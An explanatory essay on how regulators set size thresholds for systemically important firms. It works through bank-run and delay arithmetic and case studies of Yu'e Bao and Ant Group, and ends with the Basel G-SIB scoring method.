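# Regulatory thresholds and fast-growing digital firms that become systemically important

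## Systemic importance and the idea of an intervention threshold

An intervention threshold is the value at which a firm becomes subject to extra duties or scrutiny. In finance, a small lender or payment company usually has to follow only a few rules. Heavier duties, such as holding more capital or planning for an orderly closure, begin only once it reaches a certain size. Lawmakers can define the threshold in assets, customers, revenue or any other countable measure. They have extended the use of thresholds from banking to online platforms and, more recently, to the developers of large AI models.

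An intervention threshold works when the rule covers the firm, the threshold measures something related to the harm the firm could do, and the firm grows slowly enough for supervisors to notice and respond. Digital firms make all three conditions harder to meet because they can gain tens of millions of users in a year or two and often come from outside the industry lawmakers wrote the rule for.

### How one failure spreads

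In finance, systemic risk is the risk that trouble in part of the financial system will interrupt services such as payments and credit badly enough to seriously damage the wider economy. A firm is systemically important if its own failure or disruption would do that kind of damage. A system can be fragile even if no single firm in it is systemically important.

Banks offer the clearest example of how one firm's failure can harm others. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million, mostly property loans, and owes $92 million to depositors and other lenders, leaving $8 million for its owners. If borrowers default and the bank loses $12 million, it owes $4 million more than it has. Uninsured depositors and other lenders, perhaps including other banks, take direct losses. Local businesses that paid wages through the bank and drew on its credit lines lose those services, and another bank will need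 time to learn whether they can repay a loan.

Then bank B's depositors start to worry, because it holds much the same loans as bank A. Suppose its balance sheet looks as bank A's did before the defaults, with $10 million in cash. If depositors withdraw $20 million, bank B has to find another $10 million quickly. If buyers will pay only 80 cents on the dollar, it must sell loans with a book value of $12.5 million, losing $2.5 million, or nearly a third of its owners' money. At that price, its remaining loans would not cover its remaining debts. Bank C never dealt with either bank, but it owns similar loans and now has to explain what they are worth.

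Something similar happened to small American banks in 2008. In *Too Many to Fail*, Kress and Turk (2020) describe depositors rushing to withdraw and banks selling assets in "fire sales" to pay them. Deposit insurance curbs such runs but doesn't end them, because in the United States it covers only up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, and businesses often keep more than that.

A government that sees the process begin has a strong reason to stop it by rescuing the bank. A bank is "too big to fail" when people expect a rescue because its collapse would cost more. Kress and Turk date the phrase to the 1984 collapse of Continental Illinois, then the largest bank failure in US history. Expecting a rescue creates what economists call moral hazard, which means that people take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. In *Regulating Fintech*, Magnuson (2018) argues that a rescue is rational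 and even desirable once trouble has started, but that banks and those who deal with them are encouraged to gamble because they know beforehand that it will come. A lender who expects the government to repay the debt has little reason to charge a reckless bank more. Regulators therefore have an interest in intervening before a firm becomes too big to fail.

### Why draw a line, and what kind

Applying the full rules to every firm from the start would burden small firms most, because much of the cost of regulation is fixed. A firm with ten employees would find it far harder than a large bank to pay for a licence application and a compliance department. In *From FinTech to TechFin*, Zetzsche, Buckley and colleagues (2018) expect that requiring a licence for everyone who analyses data would stifle innovation. They point to mobile money services such as M-Pesa, which brought basic finance to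 rural people whom banks had neglected.

Regulators also have limited staff, and many innovations fail. Online banking appeared in the United States in 1980, disappeared soon afterwards and returned successfully only in 1995, in Britain. A full rulebook written in 1980 would have applied to almost nobody. A published threshold also gives legal certainty, because a firm and its investors can check where they stand and officials cannot easily single out a company they dislike. However, firms can also see exactly how to stay below the threshold.

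The simplest threshold is a fixed number. Many of the restrictions that followed the 2008 crisis apply to US banks with at least $10 billion in assets, and the EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users. A fixed threshold is quick to apply, but it treats a firm just above it quite differently from one just below, even though the two may pose the same danger.

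A numerical threshold can create a rebuttable presumption. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, a firm above the threshold is covered unless it can show why it should not be. The regulator does not have to prove the firm's importance from scratch, and an unusual firm can argue for an exemption. Regulators can also use a weighted score that combines several measures, such as size, links to other firms and difficulty of replacement, as they do to identify global systemically important banks. A score can identify a firm that is modest in size but hard to replace, though it requires data on each measure and someone has to choose the weights.

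The last possibility is discretionary judgement, in which officials examine a firm and decide whether stricter rules should apply to it. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council can do this for financial companies that are not banks. This approach allows officials to cover a firm that no formula anticipated, but it is slow, and the firm can contest their reasoning in court. A designation is a formal decision that a named firm or service falls under the stricter rules. Regulators who act on judgement always make one, and many numerical schemes require one too, so a firm that crosses a numerical threshold may not come under the duties until it is designated.

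### Firms and activities

Regulators must also decide what a threshold applies to. Activity-based regulation covers an activity, such as lending or moving payments, regardless of who carries it out. Entity-based regulation covers a whole firm because of its type or size.

Under activity-based rules, a shopping company whose app also offers payments, loans and a savings product must meet the payment, lending and investment rules, just as a specialist in each would. This is fair to competitors, and the rules can apply from the first customer. But they don't require anyone to consider what would happen to the payments if the shopping business collapsed. Zetzsche and colleagues describe a related gap at technology groups that enter finance with data from their existing customers, which they call TechFins. If such a group places its licensed business in a subsidiary, supervisors see only a tiny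 fraction of the data and algorithms that create the risk.

Entity-based supervision can cover the whole group, but it costs much more per firm, so regulators need a way to select the groups that warrant it. In *Governing FinTech 4.0*, Arner, Buckley and colleagues (2022) propose overseeing firms by activity throughout and adding supervision of specific entities as their scale and connections grow. This approach is sensible, but the regulator must still decide when a particular firm has grown enough to need the added supervision.

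### From "too small to care" to "too big to fail"

The literature on fintech (the use of technology to deliver financial services) describes this progression as a passage from "too small to care" to "too big to fail". Douglas Arner and Janos Barberis introduced the idea in a talk at the University of Hong Kong in April 2015. The middle term, "too large to ignore", had appeared in print by the end of that year in *The Evolution of Fintech*, by Arner, Barberis and Ross Buckley. Although the progression warns against regulating too late, the paper also advised against regulating new firms too early or too rigidly.

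Zetzsche and colleagues, a group that includes all three, later numbered the stages and attached duties to them. Firms too small to care about would be exempt. They suggest that the exemption might end where a firm's data covers "perhaps 1–5%" of a market's population. In their example, a company that analyses 400,000 people, with 25,000 data points per person, handles 10 billion data points. Below that level, they think it is unlikely to create systemic risk unless the market is tiny. They say they took the 25,000 figure arbitrarily from a remark by Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, about how much his company knew about each customer.

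Under the proposal, regulators would gain access to a firm's data-based business models and algorithms once it is too large to ignore. The proposal sets no numerical threshold for systemic importance, leaving it to the regulator's judgement. A firm would qualify, for example, if its data is essential to a systemically significant financial institution, or if it is the main route to customers for several institutions that are collectively significant. In the first case, the regulator could make the institution diversify its sources of data. In the second, the proposed measures include separating the financial business from the rest of the group, setting minimum capital requirements, and creating a power to close the activity or appoint a commissioner to run it.

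Arner and colleagues kept the same three terms in 2022 and wanted obligations to rise steadily from one stage to the next. The boundaries between stages remain loose and the proposed figures are placeholders, so the sequence is best read as a way of describing a firm's growth.

The idea of an intervention threshold suggests that intervention should have the fewest drawbacks when a firm is between too small to care about and too big to fail. While a firm is small, a regulator can hardly tell it from the hundreds of others that will stay small or disappear. Once it is too big to fail, a forceful measure may set off the disruption that the regulator fears. In between, the firm has the revenue and staff to comply, and competitors could still absorb its customers if it had to close. This reasoning doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the drawbacks, though one would help in deciding where the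 middle stage begins.

A firm may pass through this stage before anyone acts. The slides *FinTech and Disruptive Innovation* (2022) call company size an inadequate gauge of risk, partly because some small companies grow exponentially into systemic ones. Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money market fund sold through a payment app, was the fourth largest such fund in the world within a year of its launch. Its rank by assets does not prove that its failure would have spread, but a supervisor relying on annual figures would have seen it at most once during that rise. Zetzsche and colleagues also expect that, while supervisors wait, licensed firms will lose business to unlicensed ones and risk will build up where no supervisor is watching.

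### Many small failures

All of this assumes that firms become more dangerous as they grow. Kress and Turk think American policy since 2008 has relied far too heavily on that assumption. They study community banks, roughly those with less than $10 billion in assets, and argue that these banks fail in large numbers at once because they resemble one another. They make similar loans, so one slump in commercial property hits them all. They also depend on similar funding, and news of a run on one bank gives depositors at others a reason to leave. When the few controlling shareholders of a community bank see trouble coming, they can also pay themselves special dividends just when the bank needs the money.

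About 9,000 US banks failed in the 1930s. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, some 1,300 thrifts (savings institutions) and 3,000 banks failed, costing the federal agencies that dealt with them $360 billion. Between 2008 and 2013, the government closed or otherwise resolved 489 banks, all but nine of them community banks.

Magnuson reaches a similar conclusion about fintech start-ups for different reasons. Small firms with narrow businesses are more exposed to shocks than large institutions, and the shocks are more likely to spread to others in the industry. Regulators know little about how these markets work, and the many participants find it hard to cooperate. In a discussion of British buy-now-pay-later lending, Economics Observatory likewise warns that distress among small, interconnected firms with thin reserves may spread quickly even where none is too big to fail.

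Counts of failed banks are imperfect evidence against thresholds because they omit giants that the government rescued, which are the very cases that the phrase "too big to fail" describes. Kress and Turk also note that the collapses of Continental Illinois and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had negligible effects on the broader economy, but the authorities arranged rescues in both cases, and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. They acknowledge that for most of the earlier history, the country had few large banks that could fail.

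Small firms can still do serious harm if many of them fail together. In 2011 community banks held only 14 percent of the banking industry's assets but 46 percent of its small loans to farms and businesses. If many of these banks close at once, borrowers lose a service that large banks do not readily replace. Regulators will get no warning of this from a threshold applied to one firm at a time. Kress and Turk want stress tests of the whole community bank sector to find weaknesses that the banks share. Activity-based rules can also help, because they apply to small firms even if none of them grows.

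The objection shows that a size threshold is insufficient, but a single very large firm can still pose a risk, so a regulator who accepts the objection needs a second instrument alongside the threshold. Both problems can also arise in one company. If hundreds of small firms depend on the same technology supplier, an interruption there can stop them all on the same day, so the supplier may be systemically important even though each of its customers is too small to matter on its own.

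## How a digital firm gets past the point of intervention

A digital firm can become systemically important before stricter rules reach it because it grows faster than the regulator acts (speed), because it is small by the rule's measure but large by the one that matters (measure), or because the rule doesn't cover its kind of firm (scope). A regulator has to know which of these problems it faces, because lowering an asset threshold gives it more time to act on a fast-growing bank but does nothing about a lender whose loans are held by other firms.

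The Kenyan mobile money service M-Pesa grew unusually fast. Within three years it had over 18 million customers and carried payments equal to 43 percent of Kenya's GDP, according to *FinTech and Disruptive Innovation*. That percentage overstates its weight in the economy, since a payment service counts the same shilling each time it changes hands, but by then M-Pesa had become part of national infrastructure. Conventional banks can also grow faster than supervisors respond, as Silicon Valley Bank did before it failed in 2023.

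A rule that counts only the loans on a firm's own balance sheet can miss most of the lending it arranges. Ant Group, the Chinese payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, funded just two percent of the loans made through its app in 2020, according to *China’s fintech giant Ant Financial reined in by politics* by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Banks and other investors supplied the rest, which such a rule would not have counted.

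*Public policy for big techs in finance* (Carstens, 2021) observed that authorities apply the label "systemically important financial institution" almost exclusively to traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, thought that China's largest mobile money providers and the main cloud suppliers to finance might already be too big to fail. The European Union also faced a question of scope, over whether ChatGPT counts as a search engine.

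### How a platform carries its users into finance

In *Big tech in finance* (2019), the BIS attributed the growth of such companies to a "data-network-activities loop". An online marketplace, for example, struggles at first because buyers won't come without sellers, nor sellers without buyers. It solves this by charging less to whichever side does more to attract the other. Once enough people have joined, each new buyer or seller makes the site more useful to the other side, so growth accelerates, while the average cost of serving a user falls.

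The company's records of all this trade show what each merchant sells, how sales vary with the season and how often customers complain. The company can use this data to judge whether merchants are likely to repay a loan, even those who have no audited accounts and whom a bank would turn away. It can also collect repayments directly from the sales revenue that passes through their payment accounts. Lending is a new activity that gives merchants another reason to stay and produces more data, so the loop starts again from a larger base.

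Payments are usually the first financial service a digital firm offers. On a shopping site, the buyer wants the goods before paying and the seller wants the money before shipping, so the site offers a payment service that guarantees both delivery and payment. Millions of people then have an account with the company, often with money in it, which makes it easy to add a savings product. Banks also have many customers, but most countries separate banking from commerce, so a bank sees little beyond its customers' account transactions.

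Buchak, Hu and Wei (2025), in *FinTech as a Financial Liberator*, tested whether a platform's existing users take up its new financial products. They studied Yu'e Bao, the money market fund that Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, began offering in June 2013. A money market fund pools savers' cash and lends it out for short periods, and savers tend to treat it like a bank deposit. The study compared the number of Alipay users per resident in each Chinese city in 2012 with later adoption of the fund. A city with 1 percent more Alipay adoption had about 1.1 percent more adoption of the fund in the following year, after controlling for local income, population and the density of bank branches. These controls can't fully account for the possibility that people in some cities may be quicker to try any new app, but Buchak and colleagues also found that mutual funds grew significantly faster when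 they gained distribution through a large platform.

A large user base does not by itself make a firm's financial product large. Tencent's messaging service WeChat had more than 600 million users in early 2014, but few had linked it to a bank account (Swanson 2014, *Internet Finance in China*). That spring, the fund that Tencent sold through WeChat had about 82 billion yuan, while Yu'e Bao, which was sold through Alipay, had well over 500 billion. Alipay's users already kept money in their accounts and were used to spending from them.

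Setting a threshold is difficult because a company "could be small in financial services and yet rapidly establish a dominant position", as the BIS put it. When the BIS wrote this, financial services brought in only about 11 percent of big technology companies' revenues. A supervisor who looks only at the financial business sees a newcomer with no customers, but the best predictor of that business's size a year later is the number of people who already use the parent company's other services.

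### The arithmetic of delay

Regulatory delay is the time between when a firm crosses a threshold and when the resulting duties bind it. The firm keeps growing while officials collect the figures, designate it and give it time to comply.

Suppose the firm crosses the threshold at size T and grows at a rate g each year. If the duties take D years to bind, its size by then is T(1+g)^D. Let S be the size at which its failure would become systemic. The duties bind in time only if T(1+g)^D is no greater than S, so the threshold must be no higher than S/(1+g)^D. With S set at 100, the highest workable thresholds are as follows.

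| Annual growth | Delay of 6 months | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 91 | 83 |
| 100% | 71 | 50 | 25 |
| 300% | 50 | 25 | 6 |

A two-year delay before intervention hardly matters for a firm growing at 10 percent a year. For a firm that quadruples every year, the regulator has to set the threshold at 6 percent of systemic size to act in time. Many firms that never come near systemic size will cross that threshold and bear the cost of compliance. Cutting the delay to six months would let the regulator raise the threshold to 50 percent and still act in time, which would spare most of those firms.

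If a regulator underestimates a firm's growth, the firm can be much larger than planned by the time regulation applies. A regulator who expects a firm to double each year and has a two-year delay will choose a threshold of 25, so that the firm is at 100 when the duties begin. If the firm triples each year instead, it will be at 225.

The formula assumes that growth is constant and that S is known and fixed. But growth slows as a firm runs out of new customers or rivals copy it, so a rate measured early on will make the safe threshold look lower than it is. Nobody knows S, either. If officials can say only that it lies between 50 and 150, the threshold for a firm that doubles each year, with the same two-year delay, lies between 12.5 and 37.5. S may also change while the firm stays the same size, for instance if other institutions come to depend on the firm.

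### Yu'e Bao

When Yu'e Bao launched in June 2013, Alipay had more than 300 million users, and the money in their accounts earned no interest. Yu'e Bao let them move it with a click into a fund run by Tianhong Asset Management, a minor firm in which Alibaba bought a 51 percent stake that October. The minimum investment was one yuan, and users could withdraw at any time or pay for their shopping directly from the fund. Swanson reports that the product took six months from design to launch.

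Yu'e Bao also paid much more interest than a bank. Chinese rules capped interest on one-year deposits at 3.3 percent, and banks paid about 0.35 percent on money customers could withdraw at will. No such cap applied when banks borrowed in the wholesale market, where a cash shortage in June 2013 drove the one-week rate as high as 13 percent. Yu'e Bao lent in that market and advertised up to 6.58 percent in January 2014, according to a June 2014 article in the finance magazine Institutional Investor. Much of the money savers withdrew from banks was lent back to banks through the fund at higher interest rates.

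Within six months of its launch, Yu'e Bao had 40 million users and about 185 billion yuan. It had 49 million users by mid-January 2014, and its assets grew to some 400 billion yuan by mid-February and 540 billion by the end of March. A month later it held 554 billion yuan for 81 million investors, which was 38 percent of all the money in Chinese money market funds. In the first quarter of 2017 it reached $165 billion and overtook a JPMorgan fund to become the largest money market fund in the world, according to April Ma's *Yu'e Bao Becomes World's Largest Money Market Fund* in the Chinese business publication Caixin. It had around 350 million customers within five years of its launch, and its assets peaked at nearly 1.7 trillion yuan in 2018.

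A growth rate can be very misleading. The fund nearly tripled in the first quarter of 2014, but it grew by less than 3 percent in April and then took about four years to triple again. Had it kept up its first-quarter pace for another year, it would have held some 40 trillion yuan by March 2015, more than a third of the 104 trillion that all Chinese banks held in deposits at the end of 2013.

They also show a limit of the formula. Suppose the fund became systemic at 540 billion yuan, a size it reached nine months after its launch. With a delay of more than nine months, no threshold on the fund's own assets, however low, would have brought it under the duties in time. The regulator would have needed a rule that applied to such funds from the first customer, or one triggered by Alipay's 300 million users. Otherwise, it could have acted before the launch, as regulators did with Libra, the digital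 currency Facebook proposed in 2019.

It is hard to say whether 540 billion yuan was systemic. Chinese banks held nearly 190 times as much in deposits, and an analyst at Standard & Poor's told Institutional Investor that the fund did little harm to banks' liquidity, since most of the money flowed back to them. The danger was a rapid withdrawal, because customers could take their money out the same day while about 90 percent of the fund was in bank deposits with terms of seven days to a month. An economist at the brokerage Haitong International said that the fund kept around 5 percent in reserve, whereas banks had to hold 20 percent of their deposits at the central bank. On the April figures, that reserve was about 28 billion yuan, and it would have run out if each of the 81 million investors had withdrawn 340 yuan from an average balance of about 6,800.

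The fund experienced a small version of this in February 2014, when its posted yield briefly fell to zero and customers rushed to withdraw their money. They stopped after Alipay explained that the zero was a technical error. Tianhong then limited withdrawals to 50,000 yuan a day. In a real run, the fund would have had to withdraw its deposits, mostly from smaller banks, because most of the five largest state banks had refused them. A failure in 2014 could plausibly have hurt many small banks, but it is much less clear that it would have damaged the whole system.

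The central bank and the securities regulator imposed their main limits in June 2018. They capped instant withdrawals from any money market fund at 10,000 yuan and barred technology companies from advancing their own cash to make withdrawals instant, leaving that service to qualified banks. According to company figures that April Ma reported in 2017, about 85 percent of individual accounts held less than 10,000 yuan, so most savers would hardly have noticed the cap, but it slowed withdrawals of the large balances that could drain the fund fastest.

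The central bank dealt with Alipay's payment accounts separately. In January 2017 it told payment companies to place 20 percent of their customers' balances in a dedicated bank account that paid no interest. It raised the share to 50 percent in April 2018 and to 100 percent from January 2019, when the money had to be held at the central bank. Payment companies could no longer invest the money or lend it out. From June 2018 they also had to settle payments through a common clearing house, which let officials see flows that had run through private arrangements between individual companies and banks.

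Yu'e Bao has since shrunk to about 708 billion yuan at the end of March 2026, less than half its peak, and it yielded 0.89 percent in early May, according to Caixin's *Yield on China’s Largest Money Market Fund Falls Below 0.9%* (2026). Falling interest rates are part of the reason, and the BIS noted in 2019 that the fund had stopped growing as rates declined. But low rates affect every money market fund, and the sector still grew to 15.6 trillion yuan, leaving Yu'e Bao with under 5 percent of it. Competition probably caused much of the rest of the decline, and a cap that removed the fund's main attraction for larger savers may have contributed.

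### Ant Group and the halted share sale

In October 2014 Alibaba moved its financial businesses, including Alipay and the Yu'e Bao fund, into a separate company, now called Ant Group. Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the separation directly to fears that the two services might pose a systemic risk. If they are right, officials were worried within sixteen months of Yu'e Bao's launch.

Four years later, Caixin's *Alipay and WeChat May Have Grown Too Big to Fail* (2018) reported that the authorities were considering putting both Ant and Tencent's payment company on a list of more than 20 systemically important institutions. Ant had over 700 million active users in China, while none of the four big state banks had as many as 600 million personal customers. Ant and Tencent together handled more than 90 percent of the mobile payments made through companies other than banks.

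Regulation of Ant's most profitable business, consumer lending, fell short in scope as well as in what it measured. Ling (2020), in *Ant Group’s Lightning Growth Shows Chinese Regulators Must Get With the Times*, contrasted two parts of the group. The national banking regulator supervised Ant's online bank, MYbank, and capped any major shareholder's stake at 30 percent. Local regulators, who lacked the capacity to oversee a company of Ant's size, supervised its consumer loan services, Huabei and Jiebei. The bank could not keep up with the group's growth, and the loan services became the group's main source of profit.

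China responded by supervising the whole group. In December 2017, the central bank began a pilot scheme for financial holding companies, which are parent companies that control several financial firms, and Ant was one of five participants. According to a timeline in the South China Morning Post, the central bank published draft rules in July 2019 and final rules in September 2020. The rules took effect on 1 November 2020, and companies then had a year to apply for a licence. Nearly four years passed between the start of the pilot and that deadline, long enough for a firm growing at 50 percent a year to become almost five times as large.

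The rules apply to non-financial companies that own two or more financial institutions, and require registered capital of at least 5 billion yuan, as Euromoney's *Are new People's Bank of China rules an anti-Ant thing?* explained. *Regulating big techs in finance* (Carstens, Claessens and colleagues, 2021) adds that the parent must meet its own capital requirements, so that money to absorb losses is available where the group needs it. It also notes that the central bank can require a group below the rules' size thresholds to form a holding company. That power guards against a badly chosen threshold but sacrifices some legal certainty.

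Ant applied to list its shares in Hong Kong and Shanghai on 25 August 2020. It hoped to raise $37 billion, which would have been a record at the time for an initial public offering. *China's markets welcome homegrown tech* (McGregor, 2020) reported an expected valuation of about $310 billion, which would have made Ant worth more than any of the four big state banks. In a speech on 24 October, its founder, Jack Ma, accused Chinese banks of having a "pawnshop mentality". On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules on online lending. The next day, two days before trading was to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, saying that Ant "may not meet listing qualifications or disclosure requirements" (Fortune, 2020). Ant then suspended the Hong Kong listing.

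The draft would have made Ant fund 30 percent of its loans itself, up from 2 percent, so its balance sheet would have begun to reflect its real role in the credit market. Caixin's *What Blew Up the Ant Group IPO?* (2020) attributes the halt to these rules, since about half of Ant's profits came from such lending and investors had to learn what the change would cost. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, includes Ma's speech among the reasons for the wider crackdown, along with official unease at the political power of companies that had outgrown the state banks. The speech may well explain why the authorities acted so abruptly that week, but it can't explain the holding company rules, which were drafted fifteen months earlier.

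### Late, or tolerant by choice

The record from 2014 suggests that regulators' restraint toward Yu'e Bao was at least partly deliberate. Banks were openly lobbying for limits on the fund, and the central bank's head of statistics called for it to hold reserves as banks do. The central bank's governor, Zhou Xiaochuan, answered that financial policy supports the use of technology and that regulators had to adapt. Zhou also favoured freeing interest rates, and Yu'e Bao pushed banks in that direction by paying savers the market rate. China removed the ceiling on deposit rates in 2015.

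Hua and Huang (2020), in *Understanding China's Fintech Sector*, offer two explanations for the restraint, and both probably contributed. Many officials valued fintech because it served people and small businesses that banks ignored, and they were reluctant to disrupt it. Chinese practice also made the agency that licensed a firm responsible for supervising it, so a firm without a licence had no supervisor. Alipay was in that position from 2004 to 2011.

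Officials seem to have tolerated Yu'e Bao deliberately. They knew about the fund, it had a licensed manager, and when they wanted to limit withdrawals in 2018, they did so with a single measure. With Ant's consumer lending, they seem more likely to have acted late. National regulators had left it to local ones and, three days before Ant's shares were due to trade, published draft rules that would reshape the business.

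Tolerating Yu'e Bao brought benefits. Buchak and colleagues found that the banks most exposed to the fund lost deposits and responded by launching similar funds, so more savers earned market rates. They found little evidence that those banks became less profitable or lent more riskily, and concluded that Yu'e Bao had not caused financial instability. Ant supplied the data, and one of the three researchers sits on the advisory council of a think tank associated with Alibaba, though the project took no money from the company. A more serious limitation is that Yu'e Bao never suffered a full run during these years, so the study can't show how banks would have coped if the fund had suddenly withdrawn its money from them.

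China was similarly patient with peer-to-peer lending, in which websites match lenders with borrowers, but the results were much worse. The first site opened in 2007, and the number peaked at more than 6,000 in 2015. Regulators set no standards until mid-2016. By then many sites were pooling investors' money and guaranteeing returns, and some were Ponzi schemes. The new rules allowed sites only to pass on information between lenders and borrowers. Most could not comply, and the industry nearly collapsed. Hua and Huang think clear standards at the start might have prevented this.

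The two readings call for different remedies. If regulators were late, they need a shorter delay, a lower threshold or an agency clearly responsible for unlicensed firms. If they chose to be tolerant, a lower threshold would have changed little, because officials who wanted the fund to grow would have raised it or granted an exemption. Regulators could have helped more by stating in advance when their tolerance would end, for example once withdrawals of a given size could exhaust the fund's reserve. Ant's investors would then have had some warning before the week of the listing.

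## Choosing what to measure

A regulator that acts promptly can still be too late if the chosen measure makes a firm look small. Before choosing a measure, it helps to separate the harm a firm's failure would do from the chance that it will fail. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, an international group of supervisors' rules for ranking the largest banks, measures only the harm. A payment company with no debts and healthy profits may be very unlikely to fail, but shops could not take payments if its computers stopped.

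The table compares seven measures of a firm's importance.

| Measure | What it tracks | How easily a regulator can observe it | How fast it moves | What it misses in a digital firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | What the firm owns and is owed | Easily, from audited accounts | Slowly | Loans it arranges but others fund |
| Revenue | What customers pay | Easily, from audited accounts | With sales, often after the service has spread | Free services, and cheap ones that customers can't do without |
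| Market value | The profits investors expect | Daily if listed, otherwise when the firm raises money | Very fast, sometimes for unrelated reasons | Harm to anyone other than investors |
| Users | Reach among the public | From the firm's own count, which depends on the definition | Very fast | How much each user relies on the service |
| Transactions | The activity passing through the firm | Well, if the regulator has access to the firm's records | Fast | Whether customers could use another service |
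| Connections | Which other firms would lose money or service | Poorly, since the data sits with many firms | In jumps, as large customers sign up | Customers who depend on it through another supplier |
| Ease of replacement | How long customers would go without | Only by investigation | Slowly, as customers build their systems around it | How many people need the service at all |

Bank rules usually start with assets because a bank's failure does much of its damage through the balance sheet. A digital firm can do a lot of business with few assets, as Ant did by arranging loans that others funded. Revenue is no better a measure for a firm that gives its service away to attract users, since the service may be widely used before it earns much.

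A threshold based on market value can identify a fast-growing firm early. It would have drawn attention to Ant while local regulators were still overseeing its consumer loans. However, a firm's share price falls when it gets into trouble, even though its customers still need it as much as before. A regulator using market value alone could therefore release a firm from supervision just as it approached failure. The Basel Committee considers a broad set of indicators more robust than measures that rely on market variables.

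User counts give early warning, and the EU's platform laws use them, but they are a poor measure of how much people depend on a service. An outage at WeChat in early 2014, when few users had linked a bank account, would have interrupted many conversations but few payments. Transactions are a closer measure of the harm an outage would cause, although a payment total can exaggerate a firm's importance, as M-Pesa's did. For AI developers, some laws use thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, which a regulator can apply before the model has any users.

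Measures of a firm's connections and how easily it can be replaced come closest to capturing the harm its failure would cause. Suppose one company processes €1 billion of payments a day, and its customers can switch to a rival within a day. Another processes €100 million a day, but its customers have built their software around it and would need 60 days to move. If both stop, the first company's customers have €1 billion of payments interrupted and the second's have €6 billion. These figures overstate the loss, since people would make some of the payments later or in cash, but the smaller company could well be more important. Companies don't publish switching times in their annual accounts, so a regulator has to ask customers, and those who have never tried to leave may not know.

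A sensible compromise is to use a fast, cheap measure to decide which firms to examine and a slower, more accurate one to decide which of them should face extra duties. The first measure must be broad, because regulators won't examine the firms it leaves out.

### The score for global banks

The score for global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, combines several of these measures in five equally weighted categories: size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. Supervisors calculate it from 13 indicators that banks report. For each indicator, they divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks and express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size.

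To score a bank, regulators average the indicators within each category, weighting them equally except under substitutability. In that category, payments and assets held in custody each count for a third, and underwriting and trading volume each count for a sixth. Regulators then cap the substitutability score at 500, average the five category scores and round to the nearest whole point. A bank that scores 130 or more is a global systemically important bank (G-SIB).

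This version of the method took effect in January 2021, and the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* still gave the same cap and cut-off in November 2026. The sample's total exposures were about €112 trillion at the end of 2024, so a bank with exactly 1.3 percent of every total would have had exposures of roughly €1.5 trillion. A score of 130 to 229 brings a capital surcharge of 1 percent, which rises in steps to 3.5 percent for scores of 530 to 629.

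Because the score is a share, the cut-off needs no adjustment for inflation or for growth in banking as a whole. The sample's exposures rose by 69 percent between 2013 and 2024, and a bank that grew at the same pace would have kept the same size score. But if every bank doubles its exposures, no score changes, even though any one bank's failure may have become more dangerous.

Now take an invented payments firm, and suppose for the moment that the supervisors have included it in their sample.

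| Category | What the firm reports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 5 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, and securities it has issued | 20 |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets in custody, underwriting and trading volume | 500 (at the cap) |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | 5 |
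| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and foreign liabilities | 60 |
| Average | | 118 |

The scores add up to 590, and a fifth of that is 118, which is 12 points below the G-SIB threshold of 130. If payments are the firm's only business in the substitutability category, it reaches the category's cap of 500 with 15 percent of the sample's payments, because payments make up a third of the category. With 60 percent of payments, its uncapped substitutability score would be 2,000 and its overall score 418. The cap keeps its overall score at 118, so no share of payments would make it a G-SIB.

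The Basel Committee introduced the cap because it found in 2013 that substitutability was affecting the scores of banks dominant in payments, underwriting and custody more than it had intended. The 2019 version of the rules shows the effect with a hypothetical bank that has 2.5 percent of total exposures but 20 percent of assets in custody. The cap lowers the bank's substitutability score from 836.6 to 500 and its overall score from 350 to 283, which reduces its surcharge from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. In the current text, the committee says it will look for another way to measure substitutability so that it can remove the cap, but the cap was still in place in November 2026.

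The payments firm would probably never receive a score. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks by exposures, the previous year's G-SIBs and any banks that national supervisors add. A size score of 5 corresponds to about €56 billion in exposures, but only banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish their indicators. A payment company may also not be a bank. Supervisors can use their judgement to designate a bank that scores below 130, but the committee expects them to do so only in exceptional cases.

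The score may still be right for its purpose. A G-SIB has to hold more capital so that it can absorb losses, and the payments firm has few loans or investments on which to lose money. The firm needs backup systems and a plan for moving customers elsewhere, because more capital would not restart a failed computer system. A regulator deciding whether to require such backups and plans should use a different measure.

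The G-SIB score is also slow. Supervisors collect year-end figures, check them over the summer and publish a list in November. If a similar procedure had covered Yu'e Bao, a list in November 2014 would have used the fund's size at the end of 2013, just before it nearly tripled. The delay matters less for banks. The 2026 list contains the same 29 banks as the 2025 list, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). BNP Paribas moved up one level and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down one. Complexity had the largest effect on changes in scores, and a regulator counting only assets would have missed that effect.

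### Averages and single tests

The payments firm fails to qualify because an average lets low scores offset a very high one. Under an "any one criterion" rule, a firm qualifies if it passes the threshold in any single category, so a threshold of 500 would cover the payments firm immediately.

Whether it is better to average a firm's scores or to set a threshold for each category depends on how the harm arises. If a bank is fairly large, fairly complex and fairly well connected, these features combine to make its failure worse, and an average reflects that. A bank that scores 200 in every category is a G-SIB, but a rule that required 500 in any one category would miss it. Separate thresholds work better when a single service can halt the economy by itself, because the firm's modest size in other respects doesn't reduce the damage.

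Although the G-SIB score is an average, a high score in one category can qualify a bank even if it scores zero in the others. A category score of 650 contributes 130 points, which is enough to qualify. For size, that would take about €7.3 trillion in exposures. Substitutability is the exception because the committee caps its contribution at 100 points. Dominance in payments or custody therefore can't qualify a bank without points from another category.

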